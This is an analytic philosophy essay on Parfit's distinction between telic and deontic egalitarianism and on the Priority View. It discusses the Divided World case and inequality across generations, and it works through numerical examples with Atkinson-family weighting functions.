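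Many people find it hard to believe that the unequal state of the Divided World is worse. They may think that inequality is not bad in itself, or that it is bad in itself only between people who are related in some way, as the two halves are not. Parfit argues that people who give the second answer are unlikely to be right about their own view. Inequality cannot have its usual bad effects between groups that have no contact, so their view implies that inequality is bad in itself only where it can also do harm. Parfit grants that this position is coherent, but he finds it implausible because it involves "a strange coincidence". A simpler explanation is that these people object to inequality's effects.

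The egalitarian might say instead that inequality is bad in itself only within one community. Parfit finds this more plausible, but thinks it suggests that she is really objecting to social injustice. She may then be a deontic egalitarian rather than a telic one.

The charge of coincidence is weaker than it looks, because something can be a condition of inequality's badness without being what makes it bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes valuing equality unconditionally from valuing it only if some further condition holds, such as that the people are equally deserving. Temkin's version of the Principle of Equality has such a condition, since it counts inequality as bad only when people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. We do not find this a strange coincidence, because fairness explains why fault and choice matter. Someone who limits the principle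 to people in contact with each other could answer Parfit by explaining equally well why contact matters.

Mere awareness does not seem to provide an explanation. Suppose that each half of the Divided World learned of the other, but that no ship could cross and nobody minded the news. The gap would be 100 before and after. It is hard to see how learning of the gap could make it bad in itself if it was not bad before. Trade gives a better explanation, since people who produce something together may each have a claim to a fair share of it. But this view is about how to divide the gains of cooperation. In *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice*, Heath (2006) defends a narrow egalitarianism of this sort that does not require us to redress natural inequalities, and he presents it as an account of justice. Parfit's diagnosis seems right here.

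Membership of a community is a stronger candidate, and the principle can be limited to members without becoming deontic. On the deontic view as Parfit defines it, injustice always involves wrongdoing, so an inequality that nobody could have prevented is not unjust. Suppose that some members of a community are born with a painful illness that nobody caused or can cure. Someone who thinks this inequality is bad apart from its effects is judging the state of affairs itself, so she is a telic egalitarian, even if she would not say the same about strangers. Parfit accepts that it makes sense to call natural inequality unfair, and he counts people who say this as telic egalitarians because they think the state of affairs is bad.

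She still has to show that she cares about membership itself and not about the effects that usually come with it. Suppose the ocean divides a single country into two provinces that lost touch long ago and have forgotten each other. If she thinks the gap between them is bad, but would not object to the same gap between two separate peoples, then membership matters to her apart from its effects, and the charge of coincidence fails. She would then face the harder question of why membership should matter. People do not usually choose their country any more than they choose to be healthy. If she objects to inequality because the worse off are not to blame for it, it is difficult to see why a border they did not choose should remove the objection.

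On a softer version of the limit, which Temkin (1995) describes in *Justice and Equality*, inequality between two people is worse the closer their social relations. This view need not favour any particular society, since inequality between two Chileans would count as much as inequality between two Americans. It avoids a sharp line at the border, but it too has to explain why social relations matter apart from their effects.

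### Other centuries and far-off lands

If the telic view covers everyone who ever lives, most of the people it compares are not alive at the same time. *Egalitarianism across Generations* (2024) argues that we should give up the view for this reason. Suppose two centuries have equal populations. In one possible history, everyone in the earlier century is at 100 and everyone in the later century is at 200. In the other, half the people in each century are at 100 and half are at 200. The average level is 150 and the average gap is 50 in both histories, so a telic view that covers everyone implies that they are equally unequal. But most of us would object far more to the history in which each century contains both rich and poor.

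A telic egalitarian can reply that when rich and poor live side by side, inequality also brings resentment, domination and injustice. We can test this reply by imagining an ocean that no one has crossed between the rich and the poor of each century. If the reply is right, it should then be much less clear that this history is worse, and it is. But *Egalitarianism across Generations* uses the reply as an objection to telic egalitarianism. If effects and relationships explain why we object more to one history than to the other, they may explain all our objections to inequality, in which case we no longer need the claim that it is bad in itself.

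The number of people in the past creates another problem. Suppose that 80 per cent of everyone who ever lives belonged to past generations and were at 50, while the rest are alive now, half at 70 and half at 100. The average gap is 11.8. If those at 70 fell to 50, it would drop to 9, because they would then be level with the many dead. The formula therefore counts the change as an improvement in equality, though it makes the worse off among the living still worse off. With *k* at 0.2, the change would still count as worse overall, but it seems odd for a view about equality to count it as better in any way. Some other measures of inequality would not count it as an improvement.

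We could avoid these results by comparing only people who are alive at the same time. *Egalitarianism across Generations* objects that people don't choose when they are born any more than where, so a telic egalitarian who ignores borders should ignore dates too. It also argues that, under special relativity, whether distant events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference, so there might be no single answer to whether people on Earth and people on a very fast spaceship were contemporaries.

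One of Temkin's examples gives a better reason for treating contemporaries differently. In it, God has two equally deserving servants. One enjoys every blessing for forty years while the other lives in misery, and then they change places for another forty. Their lives are equally good as wholes, but Temkin thinks egalitarians can still object to the arrangement. If he is right, part of what matters is how people fare compared with others at the same time, and we cannot compare ourselves with the Incas in this way. This is a principled reason to care less about inequality across centuries, but not to ignore it, because Temkin thinks that comparisons between whole lives matter too.

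Temkin leans towards the view that inequality is bad even between people who live in different societies or at different times, though with "deep reservations". In his 1995 paper, he considers the worry that, on this view, it would be better not to want our descendants to be better off than we are. He replies that there is nothing wrong with wanting an outcome that is not the best one, just as a man may want to win the lottery even if he knows it would be better for a needy family to win. Temkin also argues that if we voluntarily make our descendants better off than ourselves, the resulting inequality need not be objectionable, because we chose it. This argument applies to generations that make sacrifices for later ones, but not to the Inca peasants, who never chose to be worse off than we are. Shlomi Segall, who also thinks inequality across times and societies is bad, accepts that this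 includes the inequality between the Inca peasants and us, and thinks there is something regrettable about how much worse off they were.

Parfit is less confident. He asks why it should be bad if, "in some far off land, and quite unknown to me", other people are better off than he is. The question does not arise on the Priority View, because how much a benefit matters does not depend on whether strangers are better off. A telic egalitarian should agree that the strangers' good fortune does not harm Parfit, but she must still say that it is unfair, even though nobody has treated him unfairly and he will never learn of it. Andrea's protest about the candy gives the egalitarian only limited support, because somebody handed out the candy and could have shared it equally.

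## The view that inequality matters only as injustice

Andrea can call the unequal split of candy unfair without claiming that some states of the world are better than others. Her complaint may be against the person who handed it out and had no good reason to give Rebecca more. People who object to inequality only in this way are deontic egalitarians. They might aim at equality because they think people have a right to equal shares. Parfit treats the deontic view as a group of views, and people who hold them can disagree about who owes equality to whom.

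Parfit accepts that injustice is bad. But on the deontic view injustice always involves wrongdoing, so the badness lies in how someone produced the inequality, not in the state of affairs that resulted. Calling an inequality unjust therefore doesn't commit someone to the telic egalitarian view that the inequality itself is bad.

### Kinds of justice

Andrea's complaint is about comparative justice, since it depends on how someone else fared. Justice is non-comparative when it depends only on facts about the person concerned, such as what he deserves. Suppose two thieves each deserve a fine of 100 and a judge fines them both 300. She treats both unjustly, but she does not treat either unjustly compared with the other. If she cuts one fine to 100, that thief gets what he deserves, but the other can now complain that she has treated him worse for the same offence. Deontic egalitarians appeal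 to comparative justice, because only comparative justice makes equality our aim.

Justice can also be purely procedural, requiring only that we act in a certain way. If two patients need the only dose of a drug, we may have to hold a fair lottery. One patient then gets the drug and the other gets nothing, but neither has been treated unjustly. Justice is partly substantive when there is also a separate standard for the outcome, such as equal shares for everyone.

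Some people want equal outcomes for procedural reasons. An official who divides public land among villagers, for example, should make the plots equal because, if she gave some families more, the rest might rightly suspect favouritism. Or we may think that equality is the default, and that she needs a moral reason to depart from it. Parfit suggests a way to distinguish these beliefs from a substantive belief in equality. Suppose the official plainly tried to make the plots equal, but her measuring chain was faulty and one family got less. If we think the families should have equal plots, we have a reason to correct the mistake, but if we wanted equal plots only to avoid partiality, we don't, because she showed none.

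### Inborn talent and Rawls's word "resign"

If injustice always involves wrongdoing, an inequality that nobody could have prevented cannot be unjust. For example, some people are born healthier or more talented than others. Deontic egalitarians may agree that if we could distribute talents, it would be unjust to distribute them unequally. But we cannot, so they see nothing to regret in what Parfit calls "the random shuffling of our genes" except any bad effects it has. Many telic egalitarians, though, regret the inequality itself.

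In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls seems at first to take the deontic side. He writes that the natural distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and that only the way institutions deal with it can be just or unjust. But he then condemns aristocratic and caste societies for building nature's arbitrariness into their structure, and adds that people need not "resign themselves to these contingencies". Parfit points out that we resign ourselves only to things we think bad. Rawls also claims that, if his principles were in force, we would no longer need to see unequal natural gifts as a misfortune. Parfit concludes that Rawls is partly a telic egalitarian. When Rawls denies that natural inequality is unjust, he may only be reserving the word "unjust" for wrongdoing.

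These remarks do not settle what Rawls thought. He may have meant that we need not accept the privileges that caste societies attach to birth, which would be an objection to institutions. His remark about misfortune may count against Parfit's reading, because people would still be born with unequal talents under just institutions, and if that inequality were bad in itself, it would still be a misfortune. A telic egalitarian could reply that what matters is how well off people are, and that just institutions would stop unequal talents from making some people so much worse off.

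Parfit finds a longer argument behind Rawls's view. If manna falls from the sky and more lands on some people than on others, the difference is pure luck, and we may think it gives the lucky no claim to keep more. If everyone instead farms equally hard and equally well, but some have better soil, the difference between them still comes from nature. We can say the same if the soil is equal but some farmers were born with more skill, since their talents are also luck. Many people stop here, and think that those who become better off by working harder may keep what they gain. But the ability to make an effort may be one more inborn talent. Someone who follows the argument to its end will think it bad luck even to be the kind of person who makes poor choices.

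Even if critics find the last step absurd, Parfit warns against rejecting the whole series, because there may be good grounds for stopping earlier. He also thinks the argument shows less than it seems to. If a farmer's better soil does not justify his greater wealth, the farmer has no principled objection to our redistributing it, but it does not follow that we have any reason to redistribute it, or that we should do so equally. Utilitarians agree that nature's distribution is arbitrary, but they would replace it with whichever distribution yields the greatest sum of benefits. A deontic egalitarian who accepts every step about luck would therefore still have to explain why anyone must act.

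### The gust of wind

The contractarian philosopher David Gauthier thinks that if someone were distributing natural assets, we might reasonably suppose that the shares should be as equal as possible, but he does not object when nature distributes them unequally. To test this position, Parfit imagines that we are about to share out some resources and agree that everyone should get the same amount. A gust of wind then blows the resources out of our hands and scatters them unequally. Parfit asks whether we now have any reason to redistribute them.

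Suppose we have ten loaves for two people, and the wind leaves eight with one and two with the other. If we wanted to give them five each only to avoid favouritism, we have no reason to interfere, because no one has shown any. We also have no reason if we thought of equality as the default, since no one made this division and so no one has to justify it. Even a substantive view may give us no reason, because we may believe only that *if* we distribute, we should distribute equally. On that view, the official with the faulty chain should correct her mistake, since she did distribute the land, but the view does not apply to the loaves, which no one distributed. We have a reason to move three loaves only if we also believe that we should bring about equal shares whenever we can.

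It also matters whether the two people already had a right to five loaves each. If the wind blows my wages into your garden, they are still mine. Similarly, if we owed each person an equal share before the wind rose, we still owe it afterwards, and whoever has eight loaves is holding three that belong to the other. A deontic egalitarian who believes in such rights can therefore object to the result without thinking it bad in itself, but she must explain where the rights come from. We can easily say that we owed people equal shares of goods we held for them, but it is much harder to say this of goods nobody ever held, such as talents or fertile soil.

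On the telic view, the unequal result is bad, so we have a reason to redistribute the manna, and anyone who thinks we should not must give some reason against it. An objector might say that it can be wrong to interfere with nature even to prevent a worse outcome, as many people believe about killing one person as a means of saving several others from some natural threat. Parfit replies that taking someone's surplus manna neither injures him nor uses him as a means. The objector might say instead that the manna belongs to whoever it fell on, which Parfit finds far-fetched. Opponents of redistribution who hold a deontic view can avoid this argument, because if the wind's distribution is not bad, they have no case for redistribution to answer. Parfit remarks that this gives conservatives a stronger position.

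### What the deontic view says about the Divided World

The inequality in the Divided World involves no wrongdoing, because neither half knows of the other. It is therefore not unjust, and Parfit says that on the deontic view "there is nothing more to say". This view is about what we should do and does not rank states of affairs, so it does not imply that the two states are equally good. For the same reason, its defenders need not see anything good in levelling down.

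Deontic egalitarians can rank the two states only by appealing to some other principle. Someone whose only principle about outcomes is the Principle of Utility will think the unequal state better, since its average is 150 rather than 140. She might still think that if the two halves ever met, justice would require the rich half to bring about the equal state, even though she thinks this would make the outcome worse. Her view is coherent, and people who refuse to kill one person to save several believe something similar. But it is not what most of us have in mind when we prefer the equal state.

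### If the Atlantic is crossed

Suppose that a ship from the rich half reaches the poor half. Everyone learns of the inequality, and the rich half could send over enough resources to leave everyone at 140. Or suppose that neither half can move resources, but an outsider can. In both cases the levels are still 100 and 200, and the main deontic views differ about whether anyone now has a duty to make the transfer.

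| Reason for aiming at equality | Duty of the rich half | Duty of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid partiality when we distribute | None, since they are not distributing anything | None, unless he has goods to hand out to both halves |
| People who produce something together should share it equally | To share the gains from any trade with the poor half | None |
| Members of one community should have equal shares | None until the two halves form one community | None, unless he acts for such a community |
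| People who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a claim to be raised up | To raise the poor half | To raise the poor half |

The duty to share gains from trade would do little for the poor half. Suppose trade produces ten extra units for each pair of people, one from each half. If they split these equally, their levels rise from 100 and 200 to 105 and 205, and the gap is still 100. Parfit adds that views of this kind may give nothing to people who cannot contribute, such as children, disabled people and future generations. Views that apply only within a community disregard outsiders, however badly off they are. He points out that, because the greatest inequalities are global, people who hold such views may call for less redistribution worldwide than utilitarians do.

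After the discovery, the rich half maintain an inequality that they could remove. But they do wrong by keeping what they have only if the poor half have a claim to some of it, and the discovery alone does not give them one. Only the view in the last row does. As Parfit describes it, people who are worse off through no fault or choice of theirs have a special claim to be raised to the level of the others, but no claim that the others be brought down to theirs. The rich half cannot raise everyone to 200. If they move to the equal state, each of them loses 60 units so that someone else can gain 40. This loss is a result of meeting the poor half's claim, not part of the claim, so a defender of this view still has to say how great a loss the rich half must bear.

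The outsider owes the poor half something only on that view. An objection to inequality from T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist philosopher whose work Parfit often cites, helps explain why. It appeals to what Scanlon calls Equal Concern, and it arises when an agency is obliged to provide a benefit to a group of people and, without justification, gives more of it to some than to others. An outsider who merely has the power to help has no such obligation. If he ran a health service for both halves, he would have to treat them alike, but only in the care he provided.

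Telic egalitarians say that the gap was already bad before the ship made it possible to do something about it, while deontic egalitarians say that nothing was wrong until then. Suppose that people in the rich half suspect that there is a poorer land across the ocean, but stay at home to avoid owing its people anything. If inequality is bad, they have a reason to go and look. A deontic egalitarian could answer that it is wrong to avoid finding out about other people's claims. But if there can be no injustice until the rich have the means to share, she must explain what claims they are avoiding.

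### Bad, but not in itself

The two kinds of view may not cover every reason to care about equality. Moss (2009), in *Egalitarianism and the Value of Equality*, reports that several philosophers think Parfit's distinction leaves out "conditional" egalitarianism. O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the distinction obscures the most plausible view, which he calls Non-Intrinsic egalitarianism.

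O'Neill begins with the effects of inequality. It stigmatises people of lower status, puts some people in the power of others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and undermines fraternal relations. He claims that we object to all of these effects because they prevent people from living together as equals. He thinks relations between equals are good in themselves, not only because they make people better off. He calls it a "deep social fact" that we can generally achieve such relations only by reducing large inequalities, and that they almost always improve when we reduce inequalities. He concludes that inequality is bad, though not in itself.

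This view denies that a bare difference in levels is bad, so it is not telic in Parfit's sense. It also holds that inequality can be bad even if nobody has done wrong, so it is not deontic either. If an earthquake ruins only one part of a society, the people who lost everything may come to depend on the others and defer to them. O'Neill would object to this even though no one caused it.

None of these effects can occur between groups that cannot interact. O'Neill therefore holds that equality gives us no reason to prefer the equal state of the Divided World, though we may have some other reason. He likewise thinks the Inca peasants' suffering was bad, but not because they were worse off than we are. Once two groups interact, he thinks the gap between them matters more the closer their relations are, whether or not they share a state. So when the ship arrives, we may have reasons of equality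 that we lacked before.

The telic egalitarian's best reply is that if inequality is bad only because of the relations it produces, the rich half could remove what is bad about it by sailing home for good. Nobody would dominate anyone or feel inferior, but the levels would still be 100 and 200. O'Neill could answer that the two halves would lose the good of living together as equals. But that seems the wrong answer to give someone at 100 as the ship leaves. If she complains that this is unfair, she probably means that she has lost the chance of 40 more units, not that she has lost the chance of fraternity.

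O’Neill also objects that the telic ideal is "merely arithmetic", because its defenders can give no further reason why inequality is bad. They can reply, as Temkin does, that inequality is unfair. If we then ask why unfairness is bad when it has no effects, they may have no answer, but O’Neill is in the same position if we ask why it is good in itself for people to live as equals. Every view of this kind reaches a point where it can give no further reason. *Incas and Aliens* defends the telic view by separating the objection that it is groundless from the objection that it has counterintuitive implications, such as condemning the inequality between us and worse-off beings on other planets. The appeal to unfairness answers the first objection, but it does not make the implications about Incas or aliens any easier to accept, and here O’Neill seems to have the advantage.

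The two views also disagree about a society whose members respect each other as equals and in which nobody has power over anyone, but where half die at 40 and the rest at 80 because of an incurable inherited disease. None of O'Neill's reasons applies here, so he can regret the early deaths, as he regrets the suffering of the Incas, but he cannot object to the inequality. A telic egalitarian thinks it unfair that some people live only half as long as others, and many people will agree with her even if they have no opinion about the Incas.

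### Relations between people

In "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians should try to end oppression, which people impose on one another, and to create a society whose members stand in relations of equality. She objected that they had lost sight of these political aims by trying to correct the effects of bad luck, which they saw as a cosmic injustice. On her view, the inequality in the Divided World gives egalitarians nothing to correct, because the people at 100 may stand as equals with everyone they have ever met.

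A telic egalitarian can agree with most of this, because Anderson's claim is about what egalitarian justice should aim at, while the Principle of Equality is about which outcomes are better. Someone might think it unfair that some people are born with a painful illness and also think that states should concentrate on ending oppression, perhaps because officials who tried to measure everyone's luck would be intrusive and insulting. Anderson's argument would count against the telic view only if it showed that bad luck is not unfair, and it is hard to see how a claim about the purpose of politics could show that.

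Scanlon (2009) writes in *The diversity of objections to inequality*, first given as a lecture in 1996 in the same Kansas series as Parfit's, that his reasons for favouring equality are "quite diverse". He distinguishes six objections to inequality in a later book, described in Harvard Kennedy School's *Why Does Inequality Matter* and published under the same name. One is the objection from Equal Concern. Inequality can also create objectionable differences in status, give the rich unacceptable control over other people's lives, and make political institutions unfair. It can interfere with economic institutions, by making their procedures unfair or by depriving people of a real opportunity to take part in them. Finally, differences in income can be unfair if no one can justify the institutions that produce them. Wolff, reviewing the book in *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, notes that Scanlon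 calls his position "relational" and "pluralistic". All six objections concern people who share institutions or affect each other's lives, so none of them applies to the two halves of the Divided World.

Scanlon also compares two societies in which 99 per cent of people have the same tolerable income. The remaining 1 per cent are much richer in one society and much poorer in the other. He says the two societies may score the same on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, but we have different reasons for objecting to each. This is a problem for a telic egalitarian who uses a single measure. If 99 people are at 100, and one more person is at 150 in one society and at 50 in the other, then in both societies 99 pairs of people differ by 50 and all other pairs are equal, so the average gap is the same.

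But telic egalitarians can also count complaints. People's shortfalls from the best off add up to 4,950 in the society with one rich person and 50 in the society with one poor person. The largest shortfall from the average is 0.5 in the first society and 49.5 in the second. A telic egalitarian who accepts both measures can say that many people have a complaint in the first society and one person has a large complaint in the second. She can also accept all six of Scanlon's objections, because she holds that inequality is bad in itself, which allows it to be bad for other reasons too. She and Scanlon disagree about whether any objection remains when his six do not apply.

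### Does the division matter?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that the distinction between telic and deontic egalitarianism matters little. Parfit grants that the two views might coincide in practice, since whenever a telic view implies that some inequality is bad, a deontic view could imply that we should prevent it if we can. Either kind of view could cover all of humanity or only one community. Parfit claims only that, among the views people actually defend, the telic ones tend to have wider scope. Most of the differences in the table above are between deontic views, and they would remain if no one were a telic egalitarian.

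A telic egalitarian can reply that the views still conflict when nobody can act, as in the Divided World before the ship arrives, and that this affects what we do later. Suppose doctors could spend ten years seeking a cure for the disease that kills half of that society at 40. Everyone has a reason to want the cure, because it would save lives. If it is also unfair that some people die so much younger than others, the doctors have a further reason to look for a cure, which they would not have if the disease killed everyone at 40. On the view that unavoidable inequality is not unjust, they do not have this further reason at the start, although withholding the cure once they find it may be unjust.

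## The Priority View

A prioritarian would also want the doctors to look for a cure, because she thinks extra years matter more when they go to someone who would otherwise die at 40 than to someone who would otherwise die at 80. Her reason is not that the disease gives some people half as many years as others. She thinks extra years for the person who would die at 40 would matter just as much if nobody lived to 80. She accepts the Priority View, on which, as Parfit puts it, "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are".

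Utilitarians judge the importance of a benefit only by its size. Prioritarians think it also depends on the recipient's level, which Arneson (2022), in *Prioritarianism*, describes as how well off the person would otherwise be. He adds that the view is impartial, since a gain to one person counts as much as the same gain to anyone equally well off. Priority for the worse off is not absolute, because a large enough benefit to someone well off can outweigh a small benefit to someone badly off. Parfit thinks there may be no precise answer to how large the larger benefit must be, but that many cases would be clear.

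In one of Parfit's examples from 2012, we can help one of two strangers, either raising Tom from 10 to 20 or raising Ted from 80 to 91. Utilitarians help Ted because he would gain eleven units rather than ten. Egalitarians help Tom because this would reduce inequality. Prioritarians also help Tom, but only because he is at 10, and they would have just as strong a reason to help him if Ted were no better off than he is.

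### Breathing at altitude

On the Priority View, benefits to the worse off matter more because these people are at a low absolute level, not because they are worse off than others. The term "worse off" can obscure this because it is comparative. Parfit explains the point with an analogy. People at high altitudes find it harder to breathe, and in a sense this is because they are higher up than other people. But a climber at 6,000 metres would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived in the valley below, because the air around her would be just as thin. Similarly, a benefit to someone at 10 matters a great deal because 10 is a low level, whether or not anyone is at 80.

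Prioritarians do think it bad that some people are worse off. But Parfit explains that they regret that these people are worse off than they might have been, not that they are worse off than others. He admits in a note that he cannot call a level "lower" without comparing it with another level, so he sometimes prefers the phrase "the worse off these people are". He also quotes Joseph Raz, who wrote that we care about various inequalities because of "the hunger of the hungry" and the suffering of the ill. When we learn that someone is hungrier than her neighbours, we learn something about how hungry she is.

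The analogy shows that we can describe a fact about one person in comparative words, but not that benefits matter more at lower levels. Physics explains why the air gets thinner as we climb, but Parfit does not similarly explain why a unit of well-being should matter less as people become better off. A utilitarian could accept everything he says about mountaineers and still help Ted.

Matthew Adler has tried to supply a reason, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Suppose Juan is worse off than Iris, and we can move some well-being from her to him, so that he gains exactly as much as she loses and the gap between them shrinks. Each has a claim to the outcome that is better for them. The same amount is at stake for both, so if their levels of well-being affect the strength of their claims at all, Juan's claim must be stronger. But a utilitarian will deny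 that their levels affect it. Parfit quotes Nagel, who is not a utilitarian, as saying that the value of happiness or suffering "doesn't depend on whose it is", and adds that a utilitarian could say it doesn't depend on how well off that person is either. Parfit finds this view plausible but false. His main evidence is our judgement about cases like Tom's, which is also the evidence most vulnerable to our habit of treating well-being like money.

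### Money and well-being

Utilitarians who argue for sharing resources more equally rely on diminishing marginal utility, which is only an empirical tendency. The Priority View adds the moral claim that a given amount of well-being matters less when it goes to someone better off.

Prioritarians usually have two reasons to approve of moving money from rich to poor. Suppose a transfer lowers one person's well-being from 51 to 50 and raises another's from 10 to 14. The gain is four times the loss, so a utilitarian would approve. A prioritarian also gives each unit of the gain more weight because it goes to someone who is worse off. If we measure the importance of a change by the change in the logarithm of a person's well-being, the gain counts about seventeen times as much as the loss.

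The two reasons conflict when badly off people benefit less from resources. Parfit cites the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that this may be true of some people with disabilities. Parfit doubts that it is often true of physical disabilities, but finds it plausible for certain mental illnesses or impairments. Utilitarians must then give these people fewer resources, while Sen proposed that they should get more, or at least no fewer. Prioritarians need not agree with either. Suppose the same resources would raise someone with such an illness from 20 to 23 or a healthy person from 80 to 85. The logarithm gives more weight to the ill person's gain. But if he would rise only to 21, it gives more weight to the healthy person's gain, which is now large enough by comparison to outweigh the ill person's priority.

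Parfit calls the diminishing importance of well-being "quite secure" because it has no exceptions, whereas only most people benefit less from money as they become richer. But it has no exceptions because it is part of the Priority View, so anyone who rejects the view will reject the supposed law too. A better point in Parfit's favour is that the utilitarian argument for equality depends on a kind of coincidence, since the tendency about money merely happens to hold. The prioritarian argument doesn't, because prioritarians think benefits to the badly off matter more precisely because these people are badly off. Neither argument treats equality as good in itself. Parfit remarks that someone who kept moving resources to wherever they did most good might not notice that she was making people equal.

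Some critics doubt that we can separate the size of a benefit from how much it improves the outcome. If helping Tom would make the outcome better than helping Ted would, they say, perhaps Tom's benefit is larger. Parfit does not try to answer this objection in full, but he points out that it applies equally to egalitarians, who also believe that a smaller benefit can improve an outcome more. If the critics are right, egalitarians and prioritarians can disagree with utilitarians only about which benefits are larger.

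### One principle and no borders

Telic egalitarians need the Principle of Utility as well as the Principle of Equality. Prioritarians don't need a second principle, because their view already implies that every benefit makes things better, and that benefits matter more to people at lower levels of well-being. Parfit says we can regard the Priority View as "the only principle we need", though it can be combined with a belief in equality. He also thinks it is simpler than most egalitarian views. Prioritarians must decide how quickly the importance of benefits declines as people become better off, but they don't have to decide how to add up complaints or whether it is worse for a few people to be very poor than for many to be slightly poor.

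The Priority View can be telic or deontic. In its telic form, benefits to the worse off do more to make the outcome better. In its deontic form, we ought to give these benefits priority, but not because of how good the outcome would be. Parfit thinks this difference does not matter for most of the lecture, but it does in the Divided World. Before a ship has crossed the ocean, nobody can change the two levels, so someone who holds only the deontic form, like a deontic egalitarian, has no basis in that view for judging either state better. We need the telic form to explain the judgement that the equal state is better.

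Parfit claims that in both forms the view naturally applies to everyone. If a benefit to one person matters more because her well-being is at 100, it makes no difference whether she lives in our community or we have heard of her, so the ocean between the two populations is not a problem for prioritarians.

### Adding up weighted levels

Philosophers and economists now usually state the telic view as a formula. Instead of adding up people's levels, as utilitarians do, we first apply a function *f* to each level and then add up the results:

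*P*(*x*) = *f*(*w*₁(*x*)) + *f*(*w*₂(*x*)) + … + *f*(*w*ₙ(*x*)), with *n* = *N*.

The function must be strictly increasing, so that every benefit counts for something, and strictly concave, so that each further unit counts for less. Because each person's contribution depends only on her own level, the ranking is separable, which means that people whose levels are the same in both outcomes don't affect which outcome is better.

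The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with four people at 10, 2, 25 and 5. If we take three units from the first and give them to the second, the levels become 7, 5, 25 and 5. The total is 42 in both cases, so utilitarians are indifferent. But if *f* is the square root, the sum of the *f* values rises from 11.81 to 12.12. It would also rise with any other *f* that meets the two conditions.

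Parfit never wrote down this formula, and given his doubts about precision he might have thought it too exact. But we can use it to ask what a prioritarian must believe if she prefers the equal state of the Divided World. Unlike utilitarianism, which is a single ranking of outcomes, the Priority View is a family of rankings, one for each *f*, and not all of them put the two states in the same order.

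### How much priority the Divided World requires

For any *f*, we can find the level at which an equal state would be exactly as good as the unequal one. The two halves are the same size, so we average *f*(100) and *f*(200) and find the level whose *f* equals that average. With the natural logarithm, *f*(100) is 4.605 and *f*(200) is 5.298. Their average is 4.952, which is the logarithm of 141.4. If the logarithm is the right *f*, the equal state is better than the unequal one when its level is above 141.4 and worse when it is below.

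The functions in the table belong to a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which *f*(*w*) = *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of *w* when γ is 1. Economists call γ the inequality-aversion parameter, but a prioritarian is not averse to inequality as such. She uses γ to measure how fast the importance of a benefit declines as the recipient becomes better off. If one person is twice as well off as another, a small benefit to the worse-off person counts 2^γ times as much as the same benefit to the other.

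| *f*(level) | γ | Weight of a unit at 100, relative to one at 200 | Equal level exactly as good as 100 and 200 | Better state, if all would be at 140 | Better state, if all would be at 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level itself (utilitarian) | 0 | 1 | 150 | Unequal | Unequal |
| Square root | 0.5 | 1.41 | 145.7 | Unequal | Unequal |
| Logarithm | 1 | 2 | 141.4 | Unequal | Equal |
| Minus the reciprocal | 2 | 4 | 133.3 | Equal | Equal |

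A prioritarian who gives only weak priority to the worse off therefore prefers the unequal state. Under a logarithmic function, Parfit's judgement holds with everyone at 145, the figure he used in 1997, but not with everyone at 140, the figure he used in the lecture. Within Atkinson's family, preferring everyone at 140 requires a γ above about 1.17, and preferring everyone at 145 requires one above about 0.58. The median of 0.48 that Layard and Oparina found in the United Kingdom is below both thresholds.

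Under the logarithm, moving everyone to 140 makes the outcome worse, even though a unit at 100 counts twice as much as a unit at 200. The better-off half lose 1.5 units for each unit the worse-off half gain, so the move would be an improvement only if a unit gained counted, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as a unit lost. It counts only about 1.41 times as much, because the difference in weight shrinks as the two groups' levels converge, and at 140 a unit counts the same for everyone.

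The Priority View is thus compatible with Parfit's judgement about the Divided World but does not imply it. Parfit writes only that if we moved from telic egalitarianism to the Priority View, we "could" keep our belief that the unequal state is worse. For every equal level between 100 and 150, some versions of the view favour equality and others do not. The same is true of pluralist egalitarianism, which favours equality at 140 only if *k* exceeds 0.2, so neither explanation has an advantage here.

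We can also work backwards from the judgement to the amount of priority it requires. With γ at 1.17, one unit for someone at 20 counts nearly as much as fifteen units for someone at 200. A person who finds this excessive and has no other objection to the unequal state has a reason to doubt her preference for 140. We learn much less from Tom's case about how much priority to give, because Ted would gain only a tenth more than Tom and is far better off, so any γ above about 0.05 favours Tom.

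Choosing the city for Nagel's children requires giving more priority to the worse off than choosing equality in the Divided World does. The children are at 20 and 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The square root and the logarithm both favour the suburb. Minus the reciprocal slightly favours the city, and the two are equally good when γ is about 1.88. Within Atkinson's family, anyone who chooses the city purely on grounds of priority must therefore also prefer everyone at 140 to the unequal state. Parfit meant his figures to be rough, so we should not put much weight on the exact threshold. But someone who is sure about choosing the city and unsure about choosing equality in the Divided World may be moved by something besides the children's levels, such as what parents owe to a child in pain.

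Like the survey result, these thresholds depend on where the scale starts. If Parfit's 100 and 200 were 50 and 150 units above zero, the equally good level under the logarithm would be 136.6 on Parfit's scale, and everyone at 140 would then be the better outcome. A prioritarian who uses these functions must therefore say where zero is, as well as how quickly the importance of benefits declines.

### Who really believes in equality?

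Equality and priority often favour the same choices, so people might easily describe one belief in words that suit the other. Parfit thinks even philosophers have done this. Nagel wrote that anyone who wants to defend equality as good in itself must show that improvements for the worse off take priority over greater improvements for the better off. But someone could show this without mentioning equality, and would then have defended the Priority View.

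D. D. Raphael, in *Justice and Liberty* (1980), claimed that when we give more to someone with greater needs, we intend everyone to reach the same level of satisfaction, or at least to approach it. Richard Norman, in *Free and Equal* (1987), similarly wrote that when we give extra resources to people who are ill or disabled, the aim is for everyone to have "an equally worthwhile life". Parfit replies that we could achieve this aim just as well by making healthy people's lives less worthwhile, which can't be what Norman meant. Parfit thinks Norman's argument would be stronger without the word "equally", but it would then no longer appeal to equality.

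Parfit does not think that every egalitarian has made this mistake. G. A. Cohen held that egalitarians want to eliminate "involuntary disadvantage", by which he meant being worse off than others. No claim about absolute levels could replace this claim. Parfit also says in a note that his own *Reasons and Persons* is open to similar criticism.

Parfit suggests several reasons why people overlooked the distinction. Earlier egalitarians were often fighting for legal or political equality, or against differences in status, and the distinction does not apply to these goods. Those who did write about well-being or resources often assumed that equality would not reduce the total, or that it would at least benefit the worse off. They therefore did not consider cases where they would have had to choose between equality and priority.

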